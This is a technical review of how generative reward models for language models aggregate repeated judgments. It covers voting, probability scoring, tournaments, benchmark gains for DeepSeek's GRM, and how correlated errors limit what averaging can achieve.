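The remaining option is to read the probability that the judge assigns to its verdict. Just before it writes "A" or "B", the model has a probability for each, and a program can record, say, 0.8 for A instead of drawing one of the two. This produces a graded score from one pass, but that score depends on the critique that the judge has just written. The overall chance that the judge prefers A is an average over all the critiques it might have written:

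$$P(A) = \sum_{C} P(C)\,P(A \mid C)$$

A single token probability is $P(A \mid C)$ for one critique $C$. If that critique argued for B, the probability of A will be close to zero, however many other critiques would have argued for A. Reading the probability therefore cannot replace sampling critiques, but combining the two reduces noise. Averaging 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9 over three critiques gives a less noisy estimate of $P(A)$ than recording each as a whole vote. Liu and colleagues applied both methods to the same pairwise judge and found that voting with probabilities gained more than counting verdicts. Voting with probabilities requires access to them, which not every provider offers.

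Liu, James and colleagues (2026) argue in *JudgeMoE* that reducing a judge's distribution over possible scores to one number discards the judge's uncertainty. In their tests, soft scoring, which uses the whole distribution, usually did better than taking the single score the judge would have written. Their system combines the distributions of several judges, weighted differently for each example, before it calculates a score.

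*Who can we trust?* (2026) also uses weights. It fits a Bradley–Terry model to win probabilities from several language models. The basic version amounts to averaging the models' probabilities, so an erratic model counts as much as a reliable one. The improved version gives each model its own reliability parameter. Such parameters can't distinguish between a GRM's 32 judgments of the same answers, because all 32 come from one model. DeepSeek's meta model has to assess the individual judgments instead.

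### How other judges combine their samples

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained two kinds of judge at Meta from the same set of preference pairs. The pairwise version names the better of two answers, and a majority over 32 verdicts decides. The pointwise version reads one answer alone and scores it from 0 to 10, and a program averages the scores. Both sample at a temperature of 1.0, against 0.5 for DeepSeek's GRM, so their judgments should vary more. (Another judge has the same name. Chan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, describe a 7-billion-parameter model that benefited from extra computation mainly after reinforcement learning, much as DeepSeek's did.)

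Reading one answer at a time removes the effect of order. With 8 billion parameters and one verdict per pair, Meta's pairwise judge changed its verdict in 36.8% of PPE's checkable pairs when the answers swapped places. The pointwise judge tied in 9.4% of them. Both rates fell as the number of samples grew. But the pointwise judge never compares the answers, and its scores for good and bad answers were closer together than those of a pairwise judge that also wrote scores. DeepSeek's GRM combines features of both designs. It compares all the answers in one prompt, scores each of them, and relies on the shuffle to deal with order.

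*Reward Reasoning Model* uses a judge that compares two answers at a time, and describes two ways to apply it to larger sets. In a knockout, the answers meet in random pairs and the winners advance, which takes *n* − 1 matches. In a round-robin, every answer meets every other, which takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 matches, and the Elo system from chess turns the results into ratings. In both, the judge can decide each match by majority vote over several samples. The round-robin picked a correct solution to mathematics problems only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points more often than the knockout, although it needs four times as many matches for eight answers. However, GRPO needs a number for every answer, and a knockout identifies only the winner.

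*Voting with the Graph* (2025) gives the Elo calculation in detail. Every answer starts at 1500, and the expected result of answer *i* against answer *j* is

$$E_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\text{elo}_j - \text{elo}_i)/400}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, with about 174 Elo points to one unit of score. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The program repeatedly adjusts the ratings by up to 32 points per match, depending on how far the result differs from the expected one, until they settle. It then rescales them so that the best answer gets +1 and the worst gets −1. Rescaling removes the overall size of the differences, since eight nearly equal answers fill the same range as eight very unequal ones.

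The number of matches in a round-robin grows quickly with the number of answers, reaching 2,016 for 64 answers. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) reduces this to fewer than 192 by matching each new answer only against the current best, worst and median. An answer's share of wins then depends on which opponents it met, so a Bradley–Terry fit estimates each answer's strength with the opponents taken into account. *Reward Reasoning Model* also used a partial schedule when it trained a policy, drawing four random opponents for each of eight answers. That makes 32 matches, more than the 28 in a complete round-robin, because two answers can draw each other as opponents and meet twice.

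Every scheme of this kind must also handle contradictory verdicts. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) points out that a pairwise judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and the winner of a knockout may then depend on the bracket. Summed scores can't form such a cycle. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) keeps the knockout but has several verifiers vote in each match, one for each aspect of quality. These aspects resemble DeepSeek's principles, but each gets one vote instead of a percentage weight that the GRM may or may not apply.

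Heimdall, a judge from the Chinese company ByteDance, answers a narrower question. It reads a solution to a mathematics problem and outputs 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. Shi and Jin (2025), in *Heimdall*, combine up to 64 of these verdicts per solution by majority vote or by averaging. To choose among many solutions they group them by final answer and pick the answer $a_i$ that maximizes

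$$r(a_i) - \alpha\,\frac{\ln(NM)}{N_i M + 1}$$

Here *N* is the number of solutions, *M* the number of verdicts on each, $N_i$ the number of solutions that reached answer $a_i$, and $r(a_i)$ the average verdict on those solutions. The second term, with α set to 0.1, penalizes answers with few verdicts. Suppose there are 16 solutions with one verdict each. One answer has a single solution, which passed, so its average is 1. Another has ten solutions, of which nine passed, so its average is 0.9. The penalty lowers these averages to 0.86 and 0.87, so the second answer wins narrowly.

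This rule takes into account how often the policy reached the same answer, which DeepSeek's sum does not. It works only where answers can match exactly, which rules out essays, and Shi and Jin note that even mathematical proofs are hard to group.

These designs need very different amounts of text. The last column assumes eight answers and eight samples of each judgment, verdict or match.

| Judge | Reads at once | Writes | Texts needed |
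|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's GRM | all answers | a score for each | 8 |
| J1, pointwise (Meta) | one answer | a score | 64 |
| Heimdall | one solution | correct or incorrect | 64 |
| *Reward Reasoning Model*, knockout | two answers | the winner | 56 |
| *Reward Reasoning Model*, round-robin | two answers | the winner | 224 |

DeepSeek's prompts and judgments get longer with each added answer, so the saving is smaller than it appears from the column. Judging all the answers together seems to reduce accuracy very little, however. On RMB questions with more than two answers, the results were within half a point of those from judging in pairs.

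Two designs from 2026 put the whole comparison into one text. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters to read up to 16 solutions and write the number of the best one. This suits best-of-n selection, but it does not rank the others.

*JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write an entire panel discussion itself. The training data were about 8,500 records of real panels that had reached the right verdict. In these panels, several strong models judged a pair of answers separately, discussed it if they disagreed, and passed it to a final judge if they still could not agree. In one example, the question was how long 20 shirts take to dry if five shirts dry in four hours. Both answers were 16 hours, which is wrong because the shirts dry side by side. One panellist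 preferred the answer with the clearer explanation, the other two called a tie, and the final judge also called a tie.

The trained model generates one sample instead of several, but the opinions within it are not independent. The original panellists formed their first opinions separately, whereas the trained model writes the second panellist's opinion with the first already in its context. An early mistake can therefore influence every later opinion, while in DeepSeek's scheme it affects only one of the *k* judgments. Qian and colleagues try to counter this by rewarding panellists who change their position for good reason and penalizing discussions that turn a correct majority into a wrong verdict.

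## How much accuracy do more samples buy?

Liu and colleagues report that their main model, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, gains 4.9 points of benchmark accuracy over one randomly sampled judgment when it uses 32 judgments and the meta reward model. The gain is only 2.9 points over one greedy judgment, in which the model always writes its most likely next token, and voting alone accounts for only 1.1 of those points.

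### What the benchmarks measure

RewardBench pairs a better and a worse answer to each query, covering ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. It contains 2,985 pairs from 23 sources, according to *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has two halves, which Liu and colleagues score separately. Guessing scores 50% on each. The preference half contains people's votes between two language models' answers on the website Chatbot Arena. The correctness half uses tasks that a program can check: university-level multiple choice (MMLU-Pro), graduate-level science (GPQA), competition mathematics (MATH), short programs (MBPP-Plus) and instructions with verifiable conditions (IFEval).

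RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness across 49 kinds of task. The judge must pick the better of two answers on some questions and the best of several on others. GPT-4 rated the answers against criteria for each query and people verified the data, so a judge's score on RMB partly measures its agreement with GPT-4.

ReaLMistake presents one answer at a time and tests whether the judge can tell sound answers from faulty ones. Its measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen sound answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting half. Liu and colleagues leave ReaLMistake out of their overall score.

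### The gain depends on the starting point

| Benchmark | One greedy judgment | One random judgment | 8 votes | 32 votes | 32 with meta reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 85.2 | 87.7 | 88.5 | 90.4 |
| PPE, preference | 64.7 | 62.4 | 64.9 | 65.3 | 67.2 |
| PPE, correctness | 59.8 | 59.5 | 60.3 | 60.4 | 63.2 |
| RMB | 69.0 | 64.4 | 69.5 | 69.7 | 70.3 |
| Overall | 69.9 | 67.9 | 70.6 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

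(The main results table in the DeepSeek paper has 69.0 for RMB with 32 votes. The detailed tables have 69.7, and only that figure fits the average of 71.0.)

A GRM has to sample at random for its judgments to differ, but this lowers their accuracy. One random judgment scores two points less than one greedy judgment, so about two thirds of the 3.1 points that 32 votes add over one random judgment only make up for this loss. A greedy judgment is the better baseline for what the other 31 judgments add, because it is more accurate than a random one and takes the same compute.

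The choice of baseline also matters for the claim that SPCT's reinforcement learning stage makes a GRM benefit more from sampling. Compared with one random judgment, eight votes add 2.7 points to the fully trained model and 1.5 to the model that had only the fine-tuning stage. Compared with one greedy judgment, they add 0.7 and 0.5. The fully trained model gains more over a random judgment mostly because it loses 2.0 points when it samples at random instead of greedily, while the other model loses 1.0. A pairwise judge that DeepSeek trained on the same base model scored 67.8 with one greedy judgment, 67.6 with eight votes, and 68.1 when it voted with token probabilities.

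Most of the gain comes from the first eight judgments, and the next 24 add only 0.4 points. The meta reward model is a better use of computation, because eight judgments with it score 72.0, a point more than 32 without it. Keeping 8 of the 32 judgments instead of 16 lowers the score by 0.1 points, and keeping only 1 lowers it by 1.3. Without the meta model, the GRM scores slightly below the 71.3 that Liu and colleagues list for GPT-4o, even with 32 judgments.

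### Where the gain comes from

Compared with a greedy judgment, 32 votes add 2.5 points on RewardBench and 0.6 or 0.7 on each of the other three results, so RewardBench accounts for more than half of the overall gain. On RewardBench, difficult chat improves most, from 78.3 to 81.8, followed by reasoning, from 83.8 to 86.9. Ordinary chat, which had little room to improve, rises from 94.1 to 95.5. Compared with a random judgment, RMB gains most, at 5.3 points, but nearly all of that gain recovers accuracy that sampling had lost relative to the greedy judgment.

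The gain is largest on RewardBench, but a gain there may be weak evidence about other data. *CompassJudger-2* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's data as outdated and says that many models overfit to it. Liu and colleagues' own comparison contains a likely example. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a public scalar model, has the highest RewardBench score in the comparison, 94.1, but gets only 56.6 on each half of PPE, not far above guessing. The voting gain is still real, since voting doesn't change the model's weights and cannot itself overfit. But the gain on the other benchmarks is probably a better guide to what voting would add elsewhere.

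The meta reward model's gains are spread more evenly. Compared with plain voting, it adds 1.9 points on RewardBench, 1.9 on PPE's preference half, 2.8 on its correctness half and 0.6 on RMB. Most of the correctness gain comes from IFEval, where accuracy rises from 61.0 to 70.4, while the other four datasets gain between 0.6 and 2.6 points each. On RewardBench, the meta model raises scores by about four points each on difficult chat and reasoning, and slightly lowers them on ordinary chat and safety.

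On ReaLMistake, eight votes raise DeepSeek-GRM-27B's ROC-AUC from 72.2 to 74.4, level with GPT-4o's 74.3. This gain is larger than the gain in the overall score, and the measure may be the reason. ROC-AUC compares every sound answer with every faulty one across all queries, while RewardBench compares only the two answers in each pair. Whole-number scores from 1 to 10 leave many of the ROC-AUC comparisons tied, and totals of eight judgments break some of those ties.

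### Do varied principles drive the gain?

Going from one greedy judgment to eight votes raises the overall score by 0.5 points for a GRM that writes no principles (67.5 to 68.0) and by 0.7 points for one that does (69.9 to 70.6). Liu and colleagues suggest that the variety of principles is part of what makes sampling work, but if so, the GRM without principles should have gained much less.

Principles therefore add 2.4 points to the accuracy of a single judgment and 2.6 points to that of a vote over eight. Their effect on the gain from voting is thus only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. It comes mainly from RewardBench, where eight votes add 1.7 points with principles and 1.0 without, and from RMB, where they add 0.5 points with principles and nothing without. Liu and colleagues call principle generation crucial both for single judgments and for scaling, but their results support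 the claim about single judgments much better than the claim about scaling.

The ablation tests the effect of varied principles only indirectly, because it removes the principles altogether. A more direct test would have the GRM write one set of principles, sample eight critiques under that set, and compare their accuracy with that of eight complete judgments, each with its own principles. If variety matters, the complete judgments should be more accurate.

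Other groups have had mixed results when language models write the judging criteria. In *LegalRewardBench* (2026), models wrote a short rubric, or list of criteria, for each legal query before comparing the answers. This did not consistently improve accuracy, and the paper's likely explanation is that the models wrote generic rubrics while people wrote ones specific to the task. In *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite averaged 64.9% over a set of benchmarks when it judged directly and 71.3% when it used rubrics from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini.

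The same group trained Rubric-RM, a judge that works from rubrics. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tested the 4-billion-parameter version on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a harder successor to RewardBench. It scored 51.3% with its own rubrics and 56.5% without any. Rubric-RM writes its rubric from the query alone, whereas DeepSeek's GRM reads the answers first and can pick criteria on which they differ. That might be why principles help the GRM but not Rubric-RM, though the two judges also differ in size, training and test data.

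### Votes against a larger model

Liu and colleagues also argue that more computation at judging time can substitute for a bigger model. On RewardBench, the 27-billion-parameter GRM scores 88.5% with 32 votes, and the 671-billion-parameter version scores 88.4% with one greedy judgment. Eight judgments with the meta reward model score 89.8%.

But the larger model had much less training as a judge and skipped the reinforcement learning stage, which had raised the smaller model's RewardBench score from 84.5 to 86.0. The same improvement would have put the 671B model at about 90 with a single judgment, and it could also have voted over several. The 236B model had the same shortened training and scored only 85.3, less than the 27B model, so these results don't separate the effect of size from the effect of training. With 2,985 questions, each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so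 the 0.1-point lead is too small to be meaningful.

The smaller model has no advantage in computation either. The 671B model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token. If the judgments are of similar length, 32 from the 27B model need more than 20 times as much arithmetic as one from the 671B model. The smaller model does need less memory, which matters to anyone without the hardware to hold 671 billion parameters.

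Liu and colleagues also tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and concluded that long chains of thought do not improve general judging much. R1 scored 84.9% on RewardBench, but it had not been trained as a judge and was tested on a sample of 300 questions, which gives a standard error of about two points. Its results also varied widely by category. It scored 95.6% on reasoning, where the GRM with 32 votes scored 86.9%, and 73.3% on safety, where the GRM scored 90.0%.

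### Questions with a right answer

Voting helps least on the correctness half of PPE. DeepSeek-GRM-27B scores 59.8% with one greedy judgment and 60.4% with 32 votes. A scalar reward model that DeepSeek trained on the same base gets 66.7%, with a single pass per answer. The datasets behind the average show how little the votes can do:

| Dataset | One greedy judgment | 32 votes | Scalar model | One judgment with the correct answer supplied |
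|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 64.8 | 65.5 | 68.8 | 98.2 |
| MATH | 68.8 | 69.4 | 73.2 | 97.5 |
| GPQA | 55.6 | 56.0 | 56.8 | 99.8 |
| MBPP-Plus | 50.1 | 49.9 | 68.8 | 86.6 |
| IFEval | 59.8 | 61.0 | 66.0 | 75.9 |

On MBPP-Plus the GRM is no better than chance at telling a working program from a broken one, and 32 samples are no more accurate than one. Liu and colleagues suggest that scalar models pick up hidden features of correct solutions, while a GRM has to reason through each answer explicitly and isn't yet good enough at it.

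The last column supports them. When the prompt includes the correct answer, the GRM's accuracy on the whole correctness half rises to 91.6%. It can match an answer against a solution but usually cannot find the solution itself. Supplying the answer has limited practical use, because open-ended requests have no reference answer, and where one exists a program can often do the comparison. IFEval gains least, probably because many different answers can meet its conditions.

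The scalar model is not a good replacement in general. It also beats the GRM on PPE's preference half, with 68.3, but it scores 57.9 on RMB and 51.0% on RMB's harmlessness pairs, which is about chance. Its overall score is 68.6.

Better reasoning improves a judge's accuracy on these questions far more than extra votes do. *Reward Reasoning Model* compares judges by their average accuracy on MMLU-Pro, MATH and GPQA. DeepSeek's GRM gets 63.6% with 32 votes, while the paper's own 7-billion-parameter judge gets 70.3% with a single judgment and its 32-billion-parameter judge gets 80.7%. Both of the paper's judges started from models that had learned long step-by-step reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, whereas DeepSeek's GRM started from the older Gemma-2.

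### What goes wrong in the errors

Liu and colleagues examined ten errors per benchmark and attributed most of them to the critiques, which fits this picture. A GRM that miscounts or lacks the expert knowledge to check a claim will tend to repeat the error in every judgment, whatever principles it writes first. The cryptocurrency judgment is an extreme case, since no number of samples will give the model access to live prices. Liu and colleagues propose tools instead, such as a code interpreter for calculations and pattern matching, and a search engine for facts.

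In a few of the errors, the person who checked them sided with the GRM over the benchmark's label. Wrong or debatable labels limit the score any judge can reach, and a judge that moves closer to the truth will lose points on them. Ten errors per benchmark are too few to estimate how common such labels are. If three of the ten had bad labels, the true share of errors with bad labels could plausibly be anywhere from under 10% to over 60%.

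### How other judges gain from voting

Later judges that choose between two answers show gains of a similar size:

| Judge | Test | One judgment | With votes | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reward Reasoning Model*, 7B | RewardBench | 82.2 | 84.8 | 16 |
| *Reward Reasoning Model*, 32B | RewardBench | 91.2 | 91.9 | 16 |
| *Reward Reasoning Model*, 7B | MMLU-Pro, MATH, GPQA | 70.3 | 72.4 | 5 |
| *Reward Reasoning Model*, 32B | MMLU-Pro, MATH, GPQA | 80.7 | 81.7 | 5 |
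| Rubric-RM, 4B | average of ten results | 68.4 | 70.3 | 5 |
| Rubric-RM, 8B | average of ten results | 70.1 | 73.0 | 5 |

Voting adds between 0.7 and 2.9 points. By comparison, the 32B version of the *Reward Reasoning Model* judge scores nine points higher on RewardBench than the 7B version, though their training data also differed somewhat. The 32B version gains less from voting than the 7B version, but the larger Rubric-RM judge gains more than the smaller one, so there is no clear pattern with size. Voting helped the 32B *Reward Reasoning Model* judge more when it had to pick the best of 32 answers in a knockout, where five votes per match raised the share of correct picks from 77.4% to 79.7%.

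*R1-Reward* (2025) tests a judge of answers about images, whose accuracy was 85.3% with five votes and 86.5% with fifteen. The paper also reports that at least one of the fifteen judgments was right almost 100% of the time, and treats this as a sign of untapped potential. But with only two possible verdicts, fifteen random guesses would include the right one 99.997% of the time, so the figure is not evidence of the judge's ability.

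In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied a different task, in which a judge decides whether a long research report or the record of a coding session meets one criterion. They had six models vote repeatedly on the same items, and most of the improvement came within the first three to five votes. The gains were larger for the coding records, which average 49,000 tokens, than for the reports, which average 7,000.

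Accuracy does not have to rise with votes at all. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) classifies the possible curves for majority votes between two options. Let *Q* be the judge's chance of being right on an item, which varies from item to item. As the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches

$$P(Q > \tfrac{1}{2}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(Q = \tfrac{1}{2})$$

which is the share of items that the judge gets right more often than not, plus half of those on which it is at chance. Take three judges that are each right 75% of the time with one vote. The first has a 75% chance on every item, and voting takes it towards 100%. The second is always right on three quarters of the items and always wrong on the rest, so it stays at 75%. The third is always right on 60% of the items and has a 37.5% chance on the others, and voting lowers its accuracy to 60%. One-vote accuracy cannot tell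 these judges apart. The paper cites a real case in which the accuracy of GPT-4 Turbo as a judge declined slightly as votes were added.

DeepSeek adds up scores, so as samples increase, its accuracy approaches the share of items on which the right answer has the highest average score. Going from 8 to 32 votes raised the overall result by only 0.4 points, which suggests the GRM is already close to that limit.

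### Where benchmark scores stand now

Developers of new GRMs now mostly use different benchmarks from those in DeepSeek's paper. In October 2026, Li and colleagues tested EnGRICH on seven other benchmarks, including RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, which checks whether a judge notices small differences in content and ignores differences in style. RewardBench 2 has some claim to practical relevance, because 113 reward models' scores on it correlated at 0.87 with their results when picking the best of 16 answers on other tasks.

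Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, ran many judges on RewardBench 2 and six other sets:

| Judge | Type | RewardBench 2 | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | general model | 83.4 | 74.6 |
| o3 | general model | 80.1 | 73.4 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | scalar | 80.7 | 71.8 |
| URM, 8B | scalar | 80.0 | 67.7 |
| RM-NLHF, 32B (their own) | generative | 78.7 | 73.0 |
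| *Reward Reasoning Model*, 32B | generative | 73.4 | 70.1 |

A scalar model with 8 billion parameters nearly matches o3 on RewardBench 2 but falls well behind it in average score. DeepSeek's scalar model was similarly uneven, scoring well on PPE and badly on RMB. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 and o3 with stronger models, so the best current scores are probably higher.

*RLBFF* (2025) reports that a GRM judging against principles supplied to it scored 86.2% on RM-Bench and 81.4% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons. The JudgeBench score was higher than the top score on that benchmark's leaderboard in September 2025. A scalar model from the same project scored 83.6% and 76.3%, but took under a tenth of a second per judgment, while generative judges took more than 100 times as long.

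Some newer comparisons with DeepSeek's GRM may use scores that don't cover the same questions. Liang and colleagues list RMB scores of 78.8 for Qwen3-8B, a general model with no extra training as a judge, and 70.3 for DeepSeek-GRM-27B. But they study comparisons between pairs, and DeepSeek's 70.3 also averages in the harder questions with several answers. On RMB's pairs alone, DeepSeek's GRM with the meta reward model scores 79.5, so the two are about equal if the Qwen figure covers only pairs.

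Frontier models now judge well when the criterion is clear. In a test by Peng and colleagues that excluded criteria based on subjective preference, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.7% on the research reports, about the same as the human annotators' 94.5%, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.4% on the coding records, where the annotators scored 90.5%. These scores weight satisfied and unsatisfied criteria equally. Judges are much weaker on matters of taste. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, the best judge on WQ-Arena, a set of writing-quality comparisons, was Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 65.3%.

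## Which judging errors does averaging remove, and which remain?

Suppose an answer deserves 6 points, and a GRM's scores for it average 7 over thousands of judgments, with single judgments ranging from 5 to 9. The extra point is shared error, and the scatter around 7 is sampling noise. For judgment *j* of an answer with true quality *q*,

$$s_j = q + c + u_j$$

where *c* is the shared error and $u_j$ the noise. Since *c* is the gap between the GRM's long-run average score and the true quality, the noise averages zero for every answer. The mean of *k* judgments is

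$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} s_j = q + c + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} u_j$$

The shared error passes through unchanged because it is the same number in all *k* terms. The noise terms come from separate random draws, so their variances add up to *k* Var(*u*), and dividing the sum by *k* divides its variance by *k*². The error of the mean therefore has variance

$$\text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{k}$$

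where Var(*c*) measures how much the shared error differs from one answer to another.

Suppose the shared error has a standard deviation of 1.0 point on the ten-point scale and the sampling noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The total error of one judgment then has a standard deviation of √(1.0 + 2.25) = 1.80 points.

| Judgments | Noise left | Total error | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
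| 1 | 1.50 | 1.80 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 0.53 | 1.13 | 2.5 |
| 32 | 0.27 | 1.03 | 3.0 |
| no limit | 0 | 1.00 | 3.25 |

The last column uses a formula from survey statistics for the number of independent votes that would reduce the error as much as *k* correlated ones:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\text{Var}(c)}{\text{Var}(c) + \text{Var}(u)}$$

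Here ρ, the correlation between the errors of two judgments, is 1/3.25, or 0.31. The effective number of judgments cannot exceed 1/ρ, or 3.25, however many the system samples.

Many mistakes contribute to both the shared error, which averaging leaves in place, and the noise, which it reduces. Suppose a flaw should lower an answer's score by 5 points, and the GRM notices it in 20% of its judgments. The average deduction is 1 point, so the shared error is +4, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. With enough samples, the average score settles 4 points too high. The averaged scores may still rank the answers correctly, because a 1-point deduction puts the flawed answer behind an otherwise equal one. Averaging can therefore raise accuracy on pairs while the scores stay badly wrong.

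Best-of-n selection and GRPO compare answers to the same query, so an error that shifts all their scores equally cancels out. Errors shared by the sampled judgments therefore do harm only to the extent that they differ between answers.

### One set of weights writes every judgment

In DeepSeek's method, one network writes all *k* judgments, so averaging more of them only gives a better estimate of that network's average score and cannot correct errors it always makes.

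A defender of the method could reply that varied principles turn some shared error into noise. If people fix one list of criteria and leave out factual accuracy, the omission distorts every judgment. If the GRM writes a new list each time, some lists will include accuracy and others won't, so part of the error now varies and averages out. With *p* for the list of principles, the noise on one answer splits into two parts:

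$$\text{Var}(u) = \text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[s \mid p]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(s \mid p)\big]$$

The first term is variation between lists, and the second is variation between critiques that follow the same list. Sampling critiques under one fixed list shrinks only the second term, while sampling complete judgments shrinks both. So the reply is correct in principle, but how much it matters in practice depends on the size of the first term. Even if that term is large, averaging only brings the score closer to the average over the lists this GRM tends to write. A criterion that it never writes, or writes but cannot check, still causes error shared across the samples.

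Sampling several critiques under each of several lists of principles would show how much of the error depends on the list. If errors under the same list correlate much more strongly than errors under different lists, varying the principles helps averaging remove errors. In the ablation by Liu and colleagues, removing the principles hardly changed the gain from voting, which suggests that little of the error depends on the list. Principles seem to help mainly by making each critique better, which directly lowers the error that the critiques share.

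Studies that varied the prompt instead of the principles give mixed evidence. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, reworded the instructions to two small OpenAI judges without changing their meaning, and the majority verdict changed in 25% of the cases tested. This suggests that some errors depend on the wording, so averaging over different prompts could reduce them. However, the study used only ten questions, each with two answers of similar quality, so chance could have flipped some majorities. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared judges that picked a winner directly with judges that rated both answers first. On RewardBench 2, using different prompt styles did not make the judges' errors less correlated. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, adding a new prompt also helped little compared with adding a model from a new family.

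The meta reward model can remove some shared error by changing which judgments count, but it cannot help with a flaw that no judgment mentions. In the example of the flaw that appears in 20% of critiques, suppose this filter keeps half of the judgments, including all those that mention the flaw. The flaw then appears in 40% of the remaining critiques, so the average deduction doubles to 2 points and the shared error falls from 4 points to 3. This may explain why the filter helped so much on IFEval, where plain voting had added little.

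### How strongly do repeated judgments agree in their errors?

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measured how strongly a judge's errors correlate when the same judge is sampled several times at a temperature of 0.7. On LLMBar, an adversarial benchmark of 419 answer pairs, the correlations were 0.944 to 0.972 for Alibaba's Qwen3 judges and 0.664 to 0.706 for judges from the Chinese company MiniMax. The smallest Qwen3 model scored 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

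Yang and colleagues then tried to predict the accuracy of the votes. When they assumed independent errors, their predictions for LLMBar were off by a median of 7.8 percentage points. With a beta-binomial model, they were off by 0.8 points. This model gives each question its own chance of a right verdict and uses the measured correlation to set how widely those chances vary.

DeepSeek's GRM gains more from voting than those judges did, so its errors are probably less correlated. Its overall accuracy is 67.9% for one random judgment and 71.0% for 32 votes. Applying the beta-binomial model to these figures gives a correlation of roughly 0.5 and about two effective votes. This estimate is crude because the beta-binomial model assumes majority votes on pairs, while DeepSeek adds scores, and some of the gain comes from breaking ties.

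The amount of noise also varies between questions. For each of 29 questions, Yagubyan had each of two judges compare the same pair of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority, but the median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. Each judge had eight questions with more than 20% dissent and at least eight with none. Eleven votes were enough to match the 50-vote majority 95% of the time, but that majority is only the judge's settled opinion and can still be wrong.

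### Do different models make different mistakes?

Combining judgments from several models can reduce the errors that a single model repeats, but it helps less when the models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

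In the same study, Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the other models. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, because the judge marked their errors as correct whenever it made the same ones. Policies in training may benefit similarly if they share a background with the reward model.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. The models judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even a much larger panel would be equivalent to at most about 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors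 were independent.

Some of that correlation reflects hard or ambiguous pairs, where the majority label may be debatable. To account for this, Kohli simulated independent judges with the same error rates at each level of difficulty. Their majority vote scored about 94%, against 72.0% for the real panel, and difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. GRMs always reason in writing, so they may have the same problem, though Kohli did not test one.

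Two smaller results also suggest that judges' errors are correlated. In *RoPoLL* (2026), panels of three judges were worth about one and a half independent votes. The correlation behind this figure is in whether two judges both land close to the true score. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models judged 84 cases on which a different kind of model had been confidently wrong. They gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent.

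| Source | Judges | Votes | Correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | one Qwen3 model, sampled repeatedly | 5 | 0.94–0.97 | 1.0 |
| Yang and colleagues | one MiniMax model, sampled repeatedly | 5 | 0.66–0.71 | 1.3–1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *RoPoLL* | three models | 3 | 0.45–0.53 | 1.5–1.6 |
| Kohli | nine models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
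| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |

These figures come from different tasks, so small differences between rows mean little. Overall, errors are most correlated across repeated samples of one model, and they are more correlated among strong models from competing companies than among small open models.

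More effective votes do not guarantee better verdicts. Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five small open ones and got 3.8 effective votes on RewardBench 2, where the majority vote was 91.5% accurate. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 together had only 1.4 effective votes but reached 93.3%, since each was far more accurate than the small models. In Kohli's experiment on RewardBench, the best single judge scored 95.5% and the whole panel scored 92.7%.

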